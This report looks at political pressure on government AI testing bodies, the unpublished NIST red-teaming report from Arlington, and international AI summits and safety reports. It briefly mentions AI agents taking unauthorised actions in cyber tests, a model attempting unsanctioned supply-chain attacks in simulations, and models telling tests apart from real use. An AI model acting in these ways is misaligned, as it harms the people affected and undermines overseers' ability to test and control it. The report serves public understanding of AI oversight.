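# Political pressure on government AI evaluators to soften risk findings

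## How governments test AI models and where politics can enter

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States soon followed with one that grew out of an executive order President Biden signed that year. The institutes focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Staff try to get a model to help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, to deceive the people running it, or to ignore the safeguards its developer built. Testing a model before its public release is called pre-deployment evaluation.

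Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and is still abbreviated as UK AISI. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department.

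The testers are government employees who answer to politicians. Those politicians may want to attract AI companies, win a technology race or keep an ally happy, and an alarming test result can hinder all of these goals. It is hard to judge from outside whether politics has changed what the testers publish, partly because most of their work is confidential even without political interference.

### From obtaining a model to releasing a report

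Ministers first decide which risks UK AISI looks for, and they can change the list. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which a minister presented to Parliament, set out four areas: capabilities that help people do harm, damage to society such as bias and manipulation, weak safeguards, and loss of human control. In the United States, the commerce secretary has the same power. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), CAISI renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to fit his directives. Staff then choose which models to test. The AI Safety Institute (2024) explained that it could not test every release, so it chose models by estimated risk, based on the computing power used in training and how widely available the model would be.

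Next the institute needs access to the model, which the developer can refuse because neither body can compel it. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that covered major new models before and after release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described them as not legally binding. British testing is voluntary too. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reported that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, wants a regulator with the power to force companies to hand models over. A month later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security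 Incidents* (2026).

A developer can also agree to testing but give the testers too little access. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, asks for a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, a way to train the model further, and the developer's own test results. Without these, testers may measure how well a model refuses and miss what it can do.

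In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during a cyber test, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, noted the sequence but found no public explanation for the refusal, so any link between the two events is a guess. Still, an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its findings even without political pressure.

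Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a Politico story relayed by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with Ticong's observation that UK AISI had been free to test Mythos 5. Whether or not the official's claim is accurate, a president's staff can delay another country's tests by asking two companies to withhold their models.

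Other parts of the US government can take more forceful action than its testers can. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

Much of a British report exists before the test begins. Staff write the methods, the comparisons and a draft of the results section, including the kind of headline claim to expect, and research directors and outside advisers can review all this before the model arrives. The institute calls the practice preregistration. Testing then goes in tiers, which it described in 2024 as an ideal it was still working towards:

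- Automated question sets take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- If those turn up something worrying, staff spend another one to two weeks probing by hand.
- The deepest tier takes several weeks. It includes full expert red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and sometimes trials of whether people do a harmful task better with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine.

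The developer sets the release date, so it largely decides how far down that list the testers get.

The developer also hears the results first. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in autumn 2024. According to NIST, they had only a limited period of access and gave Anthropic their findings before the public release. This can improve safety. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits government testers with finding weaknesses in the company's defences that its engineers then fixed. But the testers have no say over whether the model is released. UK AISI is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions.

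The public is the last to learn what government tests find, and learns only part of it. UK AISI said from the start that it would publish "a select portion" of its results and hold back proprietary, sensitive or security-related material. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and had shared its results mainly inside government and with companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since published instructions for defeating a model's safeguards would help attackers, but it would also hide a decision to suppress an embarrassing finding.

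At this last step, the head of the institute, the department above it, or the office of the president or prime minister can hold a report back. In Britain this chain changed in 2026, when Andy Burnham's government abolished the science and technology department, UK AISI's parent. *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported in September that parts of the department had still not been reassigned. By then the Cabinet Office was answering press questions about the institute. It also announced, jointly with the prime minister, the appointment of Jade Leung as the institute's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Leung had earlier been the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. Transformer mentions such ties in explaining why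 the British institute has more influence in government than the American one. The same ties can also give the government influence over the institute.

### Six routes of pressure

Pressure on a tester can take at least six forms. The two dated examples in the table are real and come from Transformer; the others are invented.

| Route | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a finding | Someone changes what the report says about the risk | An official turns "the safeguards failed" into "the safeguards could improve" |
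| Delaying or withholding it | The finding stays intact but the public gets it late or never | In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments |
| Narrowing the remit | Someone shortens the list of questions the body works on | A minister tells testers to drop bias and keep cyberattacks |
| Replacing leaders | A political superior removes the head or blocks an appointment | In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days |
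| Cutting money or staff | The body keeps its remit but can no longer carry it out | A department halves the budget, and the slow human trials go first |
| Self-censorship | Staff weaken or omit a finding because they expect trouble, without an order | A tester cuts an alarming paragraph after seeing a colleague lose a job |

One route can lead to another. A dismissal doesn't change any report by itself, but the remaining staff may write more cautiously afterwards. The effects of each route can also have innocent causes. Transformer put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times as much, with more than three times the staff. With so much less funding, CAISI will publish less than UK AISI even without political pressure.

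### Choosing the question and changing the answer

An elected government is entitled to decide what its scientists study. Money and skilled people are limited, so somebody has to choose between testing for bias and testing for help with bioweapons, and voters can remove ministers who choose badly. In a public statement to UK Parliament, ministers announced that UK AISI would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and anyone who disagreed could object. The American remit is also public. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the focus for staff. Critics may find the list too short, but setting these priorities did not change any test results.

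Interference begins when someone changes a finding or withholds it because of its content. A minister can set the institute's agenda by announcing that it will run no more bias tests, but a minister who gives the same order after reading a damning bias result, so that the report cannot appear, is suppressing a finding. To tell the two apart, an outsider would want to know whether the order came before the result, whether ministers gave it in public, and whether it would also have stopped a flattering report.

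A legitimate testing agenda can still skew what the public learns. CAISI's remit includes looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in the AI systems of America's adversaries, but it has no matching item for American systems. Even if its staff reported every result honestly, readers would hear about hidden backdoors only in foreign models. People can fairly criticize that policy, but it is not evidence that anyone doctored a report.

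### What could show that someone softened a finding

The most direct evidence comes from comparing a draft with the final text. Preregistration should make this comparison unusually good in Britain, because a version of the report exists from before anyone knew the results. But such documents are hard to obtain. When Protect Democracy sued for records of the secret US framework for evaluating frontier models, the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the pages revealed the framework "very partly". A changed sentence also does not prove a political motive, since editors correct mistakes and remove dangerous detail too.

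Testimony can show the motive for a change, because an official who was present may know who asked for it and what reason they gave. However, much of the reporting on CAISI relies on anonymous sources, who have less to lose by being wrong than witnesses who are named or under oath.

Outsiders can also study what a body publishes over time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* is a dated list, and on 28 September 2026 it included a finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. So the institute was still publishing unflattering results about a leading American company that autumn. A list like this does not show tests that went unpublished. To identify those, readers would need to know which models the testers examined, and NIST's figure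 of more than 40 evaluations does not name the models.

The remaining option is to compare a result with another body's result on the same model. Transformer noticed that the technical documents released with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have withheld findings, but it may also have had fewer people looking or have reported privately. Differences in method alone can produce a gap. In a joint exercise that NIST wrote up, Singapore's institute first scored a model at 89.9 on a set of school mathematics problems, while the American institute scored it at 96.4. After debugging, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2. Publication policy can also produce a gap. The UK and American institutes both tested the biology skills of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, but only the American results were published, as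 MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted. A comparison is informative only if both bodies had the same version of the model, similar access and similar time.

### Selective publication: an invented example

Withholding reports can mislead readers even when everything published is true. A hypothetical example shows how badly. An institute tests 100 models, 30 of which have a serious hazard, and its tests are always right. Officials release 40% of the alarming reports and 90% of the reassuring ones.

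| | Serious hazard | No serious hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 12 | 63 | 75 |
| Unpublished | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Of the 75 published reports, 12 (16%) describe a hazard. A reader who takes them for a fair sample will think hazards are about half as common as they are. In 18 of the 25 unpublished tests (72%), the institute found a hazard. So a reader who knows the release rates, and knows that the institute tested a particular model but published nothing, should be much more worried about that model than about an average one.

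The distortion comes from the gap between the two release rates, not from how many reports officials withhold. If officials released half of the alarming reports and half of the reassuring ones, the public would see 50 reports instead of 75, but 30% of them would describe a hazard, which is the true rate. A small number of published reports is therefore weak evidence of bias.

Now suppose officials stop all publication, whatever the results. All 100 tests are unpublished and 30 of them found a hazard, so a reader who hears nothing about a model should still put the chance of a hazard at 30%. This holds only if the results did not influence the decision. If officials stopped publication because one report alarmed them, the order suggests that such a report exists, but not which model it covers.

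## The AI testing report that NIST did not publish

Near the end of the Biden administration, NIST had a finished report on weaknesses in four companies' AI systems but did not publish it. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials wanted to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If so, this was anticipatory withholding, in which officials hold back a finding because they expect the next government to dislike it. It combines two of the six routes of pressure, withholding and self-censorship. Nobody has alleged that anyone rewrote the report.

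### The exercise in Virginia

The report came from Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme that NIST launched in May 2024 to study what happens when people use AI products in realistic settings. ARIA's staff planned to test each product with a fixed set of prompts, with red teaming, and with ordinary users. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to start from the risks in NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guide to the risks of generative AI.

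NIST worked on the red teaming with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises public tests of AI. The first round, held online in September and October 2024, was open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' own account, reports that 457 people enrolled and tried to break the safeguards of three language models. The organisers then drew a team from the 30 highest scorers for an exercise at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, in late October. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises WIRED's reporting, puts the number at about 40 researchers over two days, perhaps because it counts people outside the invited team.

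Four companies had volunteered a system each:

- Meta supplied its language model, Llama.
- Anote supplied a platform for building AI models.
- Synthesia supplied a generator of video avatars.
- Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco, supplied a security system.

Company representatives attended. In a blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, one of the red teamers, a humanities PhD, recalled also talking to staff from NIST, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House science office.

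The organisers wanted to find weaknesses in each system and to learn whether AI 600-1 was a useful guide to finding them. They split the red team in two and gave it six categories of risk from the framework. The testers tried to make the systems produce each kind of harmful output, then judged how well each category had worked as a guide.

The testers found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. Some systems gave out information about joining terrorist groups, and others disclosed personal data or offered guidance for cyberattacks. The safeguards had many gaps, but the count is not a failure rate. The organisers had picked the testers for their skill at breaking AI models, so an ordinary user would run into such failures far less often.

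The testers also criticised NIST's framework because some of its categories were too vague to use. Kennedy and colleagues cite the same complaint about popular lists of AI risks, which often don't fit the norms of the place where people will use a product. The report therefore described problems with both the companies' products and NIST's own guidance.

### What the witnesses said

In September 2025 the same red teamer wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report "was never published". WIRED had already reported the story by then, and the report's contents had leaked, so readers could learn roughly what NIST had withheld. In most disputes about suppressed research, outsiders have to guess what the missing document contained and whether there was any reason to suppress it.

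The organisers described the exercise publicly that October. Kennedy and colleagues name NIST as their partner for the online round and thank colleagues there, but attribute the Arlington exercise to an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". They do not give the number of weaknesses found or mention an unpublished report. Co-author Reva Schwartz had led ARIA at its launch and by then worked for a private company.

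WIRED's sources disagreed about why the report was not published. Some said officials feared the incoming administration. An anonymous participant suspected a retreat from topics linked to diversity, equity and inclusion. Others thought the report was overlooked as the government turned to the danger of AI-assisted weapons and sought closer relations with large technology firms. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco.

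Most of these witnesses are anonymous, and some were badly placed to know why the report was not published. A red teamer can say that it never appeared but would not normally attend the meeting where officials decided what to do with it. *Unofficial publication* points to the date, January 2025, and tells readers to "draw your own conclusions". The former employee worked inside the agency, but their remark was about AI research in general. The Commerce Department and NIST declined to comment, and no written order has come to light.

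The former employee's account also weakens the link with Trump. If NIST staff already struggled to publish this kind of work under Biden, the report might have gone unpublished whoever won the election.

### Testing the explanations

Officials kept publishing on AI between the election and the inauguration, so any worry about the new administration did not stop them altogether. Schwartz and colleagues dated their ARIA design document 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after the election, and it lists harmful bias among the risks of AI. On 15 January 2025, five days before the inauguration, NIST announced that the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was seeking comments on new draft guidelines about the misuse of AI.

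Those documents contain methods and advice, which are less likely to cause trouble than a list of failures in named companies' products. But US AISI had published test results for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as recently as that November. So if officials held back the Arlington report out of fear, something in it must have worried them more than those results did. It may have been the subject matter, since the exercise used a framework that covers contested topics such as bias and disinformation.

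The DEI explanation fits poorly with the Pentagon's willingness to announce findings of bias at the same time. On 2 January 2025, 18 days before Trump took office, the Defense Department announced the results of another Humane Intelligence exercise, in which more than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, tested three language models for use in military medicine. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that these included "bias related to demographics", though the department would not name the models or say much more (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes 'biases that could impact the military's healthcare system'*, 2025).

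NIST officials may have had more reason for caution than Pentagon officials, because much of their AI work came from a Biden order that Trump had promised to repeal. They may also have misjudged the new administration. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exercises much like the one in Arlington, but also for NIST to remove references to DEI and misinformation from its risk framework.

NIST did shift its focus towards weapons risks, starting before Trump took office. The Federal Register notice for the January guidelines mentions two new appendices, one on chemical and biological misuse and one on cyber misuse. A change of priorities would explain why NIST didn't repeat the Arlington exercise. It explains less well why NIST left a finished report unpublished, since the hard work was over and some of the findings concerned cyberattacks, one of the new priorities.

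The technology companies had volunteered their systems and sent people to watch, so they already knew about at least some of the failures. Publication would have revealed the failures to their customers, which gave a government courting the industry a motive to withhold the report. But officials could have protected the companies by removing their names, as the Pentagon did. No public account describes a company asking NIST to hold the report back.

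NIST may instead have held the report back for security reasons, or because it was reluctant to publish criticism of its own framework, as an agency might be under any president. Neither concern would have required it to withhold everything, since staff could have cut the technical detail and published a summary.

Singapore's government did publish the results of a similar project. In November and December 2024, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) worked with Humane Intelligence to test how language models handle different Asian languages and cultures. IMDA published the results in February 2025 as the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*. Singapore faced no change of government, and its test was explicitly about cultural bias, so the comparison can't show why NIST didn't publish. It does show that a government could publish a report on this kind of exercise within a few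 months.

Several people said politics played some part in the decision not to publish, and the timing fits, so it probably did. The evidence is much weaker on which political worry mattered, and it does not identify the official who made the decision. The new administration could also have released the report at any time after 20 January 2025, but nobody has said whether its appointees refused to or never heard of it.

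### The pilot report that NIST did publish

ARIA continued after the change of government. On 13 November 2025 NIST published a report on the programme's pilot, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (NIST AI 700-2; Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which describes tests of seven applications from five organisations. It covers the same three scenarios that the online red teamers had worked on and is much milder than the Arlington report.

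| | Unpublished Arlington report | Published pilot report |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Four, from named companies | Seven applications; example scores identify them only by letter |
| Methods | Red teaming in person | Fixed prompts, red teaming and ordinary users |
| Harms tested | Real ones, such as disclosing personal data | Mostly harmless stand-ins, such as revealing the plot of a TV series |
| Main results | 139 ways around safeguards, and criticism of AI 600-1 | A scoring method, with example scores |

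NIST (2025) used stand-in scenarios to test for serious problems without handling dangerous material. A chatbot that reveals how a series ends after promising not to might also reveal private information. A meal planner that ignores an allergy represented the risks of personalised AI, "such as harmful bias", and a travel adviser that invents landmarks represented AI that confidently states falsehoods.

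Seven annotators reviewed 508 conversations. In 49 of the 267 judgements that NIST calls calibrated (18%), they found that a rule had been broken. An application could break a rule by being too loose or too cautious, as when a chatbot refused to name an actor's other programmes, so the 18% is not a rate of harmful answers.

NIST also gave three of the applications an example score for how far they fell short of being valid and reliable, where 10 is the highest risk. The travel adviser scored 2.88, the TV chatbot 4.29 and the meal planner 6.30. Each overall score is the worst of the application's three test results. The meal planner scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts but 3.39 in red-teaming. NIST warned that the scores cannot be compared across applications.

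Online red teamers were already using the TV spoiler and holiday planning scenarios in September 2024, before the election, so NIST cannot have chosen them to make its tests inoffensive to the new administration. NIST also kept the phrase "harmful bias" in a report published ten months into Trump's term. Mark Przybocki, a NIST division chief interviewed for GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, named misinformation among the kinds of harm the pilot team had selected. The published report contains no evidence that anyone softened its findings.

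Still, the report that NIST did not publish listed failures in named products, while the pilot report it did publish contained little that would embarrass a company. The pilot report took about a year to appear, which suggests that NIST was slow with ARIA's results even when it meant to publish them. The programme has continued since then, and NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style tests in September 2026.

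### What the case implies for US AISI

Schwartz ran ARIA from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. It was separate from US AISI, although its results were meant to support US AISI's testing. The Arlington report is therefore not evidence that US AISI's staff withheld or softened anything. US AISI was publishing test results and guidelines that winter.

Both groups were under the director of NIST and, above the director, the commerce secretary. If the director or the secretary stopped the report, US AISI's staff were working for someone willing to withhold AI findings for political reasons. If a manager inside the laboratory stopped it, the case implies much less about the institute. WIRED's sources did not establish who stopped it.

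Outsiders were also unusually likely to notice that this report was missing, because about 30 members of the public had helped find the flaws and could tell a journalist when nothing came out. US AISI's tests of unreleased models involved government staff and the developer, who both had reasons to keep quiet. If officials had withheld one of those results in the same weeks, nobody might have been free to mention it.

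## The Paris summit and the international scientific reports

The Arlington report was held back in private, but Vice-President JD Vance set out the new administration's attitude to AI safety in public, at a summit in Paris three weeks after Trump's inauguration. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's closing statement. Official language about AI risk had already begun to change and has changed further since. The best evidence on whether the science has changed too comes from two projects that grew out of the same series of summits, an international scientific report and a network of AI safety institutes.

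### What governments signed at four summits

The series of summits began with Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Governments there warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not.

Six months later, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit were more specific. Their *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) named two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also planned to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the French summit.

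The Paris statement contains no thresholds. Participants in the AI Action Summit (2025) praised the two earlier meetings and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but they did not mention weapons, loss of control or catastrophe. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity". Most of the statement is about access to AI, jobs, energy and development.

The declaration of the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". One phrase seems to be adapted from the 2023 Bletchley declaration, in which governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks". In New Delhi, they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

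| Summit | Severe risks named | Who backed the text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm from frontier models, through misuse or loss of control | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, Britain and China |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | 27 countries and the EU, including the US and Britain but not China |
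| Paris, February 2025 | None | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, Britain and China |

China chose not to sign the Seoul text, since its representatives were at the ministers' meeting (MLex, 2024). The longer lists of signatories may explain part of the change in wording. Most of the countries that joined in Paris and New Delhi have no frontier developers and more reason to care about access to AI. A text that 90 governments can accept, including Russia and Iran, is also likely to be vaguer than one that 28 can accept. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the New Delhi declaration.

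### Why the United States and Britain did not sign in Paris

Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that large companies sometimes ask for safety rules because the rules keep out smaller rivals. He said the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He was arguing about regulation and how cautious governments should be, and he did not dispute any test result.

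His speech is a poor explanation for the American refusal, because the Paris statement hardly mentioned severe risk. It had passages on gender equality, human rights, sustainable development and UN talks on AI governance. The New Delhi declaration, which the United States endorsed, mentions none of those four subjects. It refers to national sovereignty and repeatedly describes its initiatives as voluntary. The Trump administration probably objected more to the other parts of the Paris statement than to its few lines on safety.

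The British government's complaint was almost the opposite of Vance's. A spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement but found it lacking in practical clarity on global governance and inadequate on national security. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which is no clearer on governance and has only general language on security. Either the government had lowered its standards or it had another reason for not endorsing the Paris statement. It may have wanted to stay close to Washington, but that is speculation.

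Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported shortly before the summit that no staff from US AISI would travel with Vance. If the report was accurate, the American delegation did not include the government's own model testers. Their absence would not have changed any test results, but it suggests that the institute had little standing with the new administration. The administration was only three weeks old, however, and may also have had other reasons for sending a small delegation.

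### The case for a broader agenda

The hosts thought earlier summits had concentrated on dangers from future models and neglected jobs, access and harms people were already suffering. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in a speech that a few companies and countries were investing record sums while most developing countries were "left out in the cold". Participants in Paris announced a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They also discussed AI's energy use, which no earlier summit in the series had done.

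Some of the scientific evidence supported the hosts' position. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published two weeks before the summit, listed scams, sexual images made without consent, biased outputs and privacy violations as established harms. Evidence for AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control was still emerging, and experts disagreed about how to interpret it. The hosts were less fair to the Bletchley declaration, in which governments had called for work on fairness, bias and privacy, although the joint work programme they agreed there was about frontier models.

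Critics replied that the Paris summit had dropped questions about AI's dangers instead of adding to them. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, said the summit had "pivoted to boosterism" when the leaders of AI companies were warning that human-level systems might be close. Lawfare described the same shift in the G7 group of rich democracies, from enthusiasm to safety concerns and back to talk of prosperity.

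The Seoul statement supports the critics on one point, that a broader agenda did not require silence about severe risk. Ministers there covered innovation and inclusion in the same document as weapons and thresholds. After Paris, setting thresholds fell largely to the companies. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks in 2025. Most of these frameworks were voluntary.

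One result of the broader agenda was a UN dialogue on AI governance. The Paris participants had reaffirmed the plan for it, and its first session took place in Geneva in July 2026. According to Brookings (2026), it was the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN member states.

### Who controls the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific assessment of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair it. He and his writers review published research and do not test models themselves. Their report is the closest thing to an agreed international account of what evaluators and other researchers have found.

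The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. Each country that attended Bletchley nominates one person to an advisory panel, which meets at least twice and comments on drafts. The secretariat collates the comments and coordinates the edits. The chair decides if the panel cannot agree, and has the last word on the scope, the choice of writers and the final wording. A member who still objects can ask for a footnote or an appendix entry. Governments have far more power over the UN climate panel's reports, whose summaries they approve line by line.

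Britain has more influence over the reports than the other governments. UK AISI has hosted the secretariat from the start, now together with Bengio's research institute, Mila, and the British Crown owns the copyright in both editions. The web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that no government influenced the content, but the UK government published the report, so this assurance is not independent. The rules protect the wording better than the publication. They include a timetable, but no way to force Britain to release a finished report or to keep paying for the next one.

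Thirty countries nominated panel members for the 2025 edition, and all of them except the United States did so again for the 2026 edition. In July 2025, months after Trump took office, the panel list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice still included Abby Warren, a US Commerce Department lawyer. Bengio later confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version.

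The Commerce Department did not explain why the United States refused to back the report, and nobody has established the reason. The United States had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026, so it may have been avoiding international commitments in general. The officials' comments are not public either. If Bengio softened anything to keep American support, the concession failed. Because he controlled the text, the refusal could not stop the report.

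### What the 2025 and 2026 editions found

Bengio's team finished the first International AI Safety Report in December 2024, so the Paris summit cannot have affected it. The second edition came out in 2026, a year after the summit, and its findings on severe risk are more alarming than those in the first. If the change in diplomatic language had influenced the science, these findings should have been milder, or at least vaguer.

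| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Models manage tasks of low and medium complexity; state-backed attackers are exploring AI | Criminals and state-linked attackers actively use AI; in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities |
| Biological weapons | One company raised its rating of its best model's risk from low to medium | Several companies added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices |
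| Loss of control | Current models lack the abilities; researchers have seen modest advances towards them | Current models still lack the abilities but are improving, and more of them can tell a test from real use |
| Bias | Evidence has increased, including evidence of subtler forms | Outside the report's scope |

This comparison is limited because models improved a great deal between the two reports, so a softened 2026 report could still be more alarming than an honest 2025 one. Readers would need the drafts to know whether someone toned down a sentence. But more than 100 experts contributed, many of them academics with no government job to lose, and a political edit to a major finding would have been hard to hide from them.

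By the second edition, the language of the ministers' forewords had moved away from that of the scientists. In 2025 the British and French ministers, Peter Kyle and Clara Chappaz, wrote of the need to "collectively master the risks of AI". In 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, introduced the second edition without using the word "risk", writing instead about trust, adoption and growth. This had no visible effect on the scientists' wording. A few pages later, they reported that pre-deployment testing had become less reliable because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

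As the last row of the table shows, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, all of which had their own sections in 2025. Bengio wrote that he did this after "extensive consultation" and to complement other efforts, including a new UN scientific panel on AI. This is a reasonable division of labour, but it also removed two subjects that the Trump administration disliked, bias and the environment, while the secretariat was based in a British institute that had stopped working on bias.

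The timing of the narrower scope makes political influence possible, but there is no direct evidence of it, and some evidence points the other way. The Paris hosts had wanted more attention to the environment and to present harms, so the new scope went against the summit's agenda. It did not win American support either. The newest edition omits the 2025 finding that evidence of bias was growing, without withdrawing it, so a policymaker who reads only that edition will not see it.

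### The network of institutes and its new name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with a promise of scientific cooperation at the Seoul summit. Its founding statement (2024) described its members as technical bodies that help governments and society "understand the risks posed by advanced AI systems". Nine countries and the European Union took part and planned joint research, shared testing methods and common ways of interpreting results.

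In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the new name to "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. It does not contain the word "risk", and "safety" appears only in the network's old name. All ten members stayed, including the United States, and Britain became the coordinator. By then the American and British institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names, so the old name no longer fitted two of the largest members. It may also have been easier for American officials to remain in a network whose name did not include a word their vice-president had mocked, though no member has said so publicly.

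The technical work changed less than the name. Members had already studied measurement before the renaming, for example in a joint mathematics test by the Singaporean and American institutes. The guidance that members completed in 2026 covers similar ground. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it explains how to choose benchmarks, make scores comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep usable logs. In a companion paper, Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, except for material such as weapons-related test questions. These documents contain no verdict on a particular model that a government could have asked someone to soften.

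The network's members disagree about whether an evaluation should use a "risk model", an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm, and this could eventually affect what evaluators report. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network listed the question as unsettled. The doubt has a technical basis, since many public benchmarks were never meant to measure danger. But from a cyber score without a risk model, a minister can learn only that one model did better than another, not whether an attacker could now break into a hospital. The French institute has since proposed that evaluators with limited resources first decide whose decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

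## Britain's AI institute after its change of name

Britain dropped "safety" from its institute's name ten months before the international network did the same. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed. He also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. UK AISI has published a good deal since, so readers can check whether its findings became milder.

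### What ministers took off the list

Rishi Sunak's government launched the institute in November 2023 and promised that it would explore every kind of risk, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the remote possibility that humanity loses control of AI.

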